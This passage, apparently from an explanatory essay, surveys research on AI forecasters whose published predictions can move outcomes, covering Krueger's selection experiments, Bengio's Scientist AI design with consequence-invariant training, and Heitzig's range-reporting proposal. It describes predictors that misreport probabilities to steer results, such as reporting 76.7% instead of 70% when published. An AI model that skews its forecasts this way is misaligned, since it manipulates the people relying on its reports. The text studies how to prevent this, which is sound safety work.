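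Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that performed worse at first because it influenced one copy would be moved to another before it could benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation system.

They built these environments to reward influence, so the results show that selection can bring out the incentive but don't show how often it does so in practice. Neither their experiments nor Hudson's tested a language model. Researchers could test one directly by giving it forecasting questions in a simulation where published forecasts move the outcomes, and telling it whether each forecast will be published or sealed. In the charity example, an honest model would report 70% either way, while a model that steered the outcome would report 70% when the forecast was sealed and 76.7% when it was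 published.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to close off some of these routes. Its central predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of data. The developers label most sources as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say without imitating their goals.

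Training has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers may not reward or select a predictor for anything that happens because people used its predictions. This rules out population-based training on published forecasts, and even choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after release. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run. The rule applies only to developers, so customers could still choose the company with the best forecasting record.

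An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), concedes that even a purely predictive system might in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling prophecies to give. The 2026 version of the design moves that choice out of the predictor. It treats publication as an action and has the predictor estimate what would happen after each possible forecast was published. In the bank example, the predictor would estimate the chance of a run if the published forecast were 10%, if it were 60%, and so on. Separate code, which people can inspect, would find the fixed points and choose between them by stated criteria, such as safety.

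If no fixed point exists, the code can publish the forecast that comes closest to being accurate. In the original social-distancing example, that forecast is 50%, which does not prevent the outbreak. The design includes a guardrail that withholds a forecast if publishing it would be much more harmful than publishing nothing. The guardrail might not help here, because the outbreak also happens if nothing is published.

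Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is at most one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

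Those figures are only illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't measure them for an actual system. They reason that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance and which consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward. This argument is weaker for small misreports, such as overstating a charity appeal's chances by a few points, because they don't require coordinated errors. The theorem isn't meant to rule out such misreports.

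Heitzig is concerned that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing between fixed points. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, such as a range, determined by a mathematical rule. Readers may narrow the range and act on any part of it, and the resulting probability must still lie inside the range. The system reports the smallest range that meets this condition.

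Under a mild assumption about how people react, this range runs from the probability without any forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. If a bank run is 25% likely when the newspaper publishes nothing, the range is 10% to 25%. If it is 65% likely, the range is 65% to 90%. The system has no choice to make, but the starting point still determines which fixed point the range includes. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every fixed point, but for this bank it would run from 10% to 90% or wider, which would give depositors very little information.

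A principal who knows she wants to avoid a bank run would do better with code that picks the 10% forecast. Heitzig's approach suits a principal who doesn't want anyone to make that choice for her readers. She would still need a way to get the forecaster to report the range honestly, and Heitzig notes that sets of probabilities are difficult to elicit with proper scoring rules.
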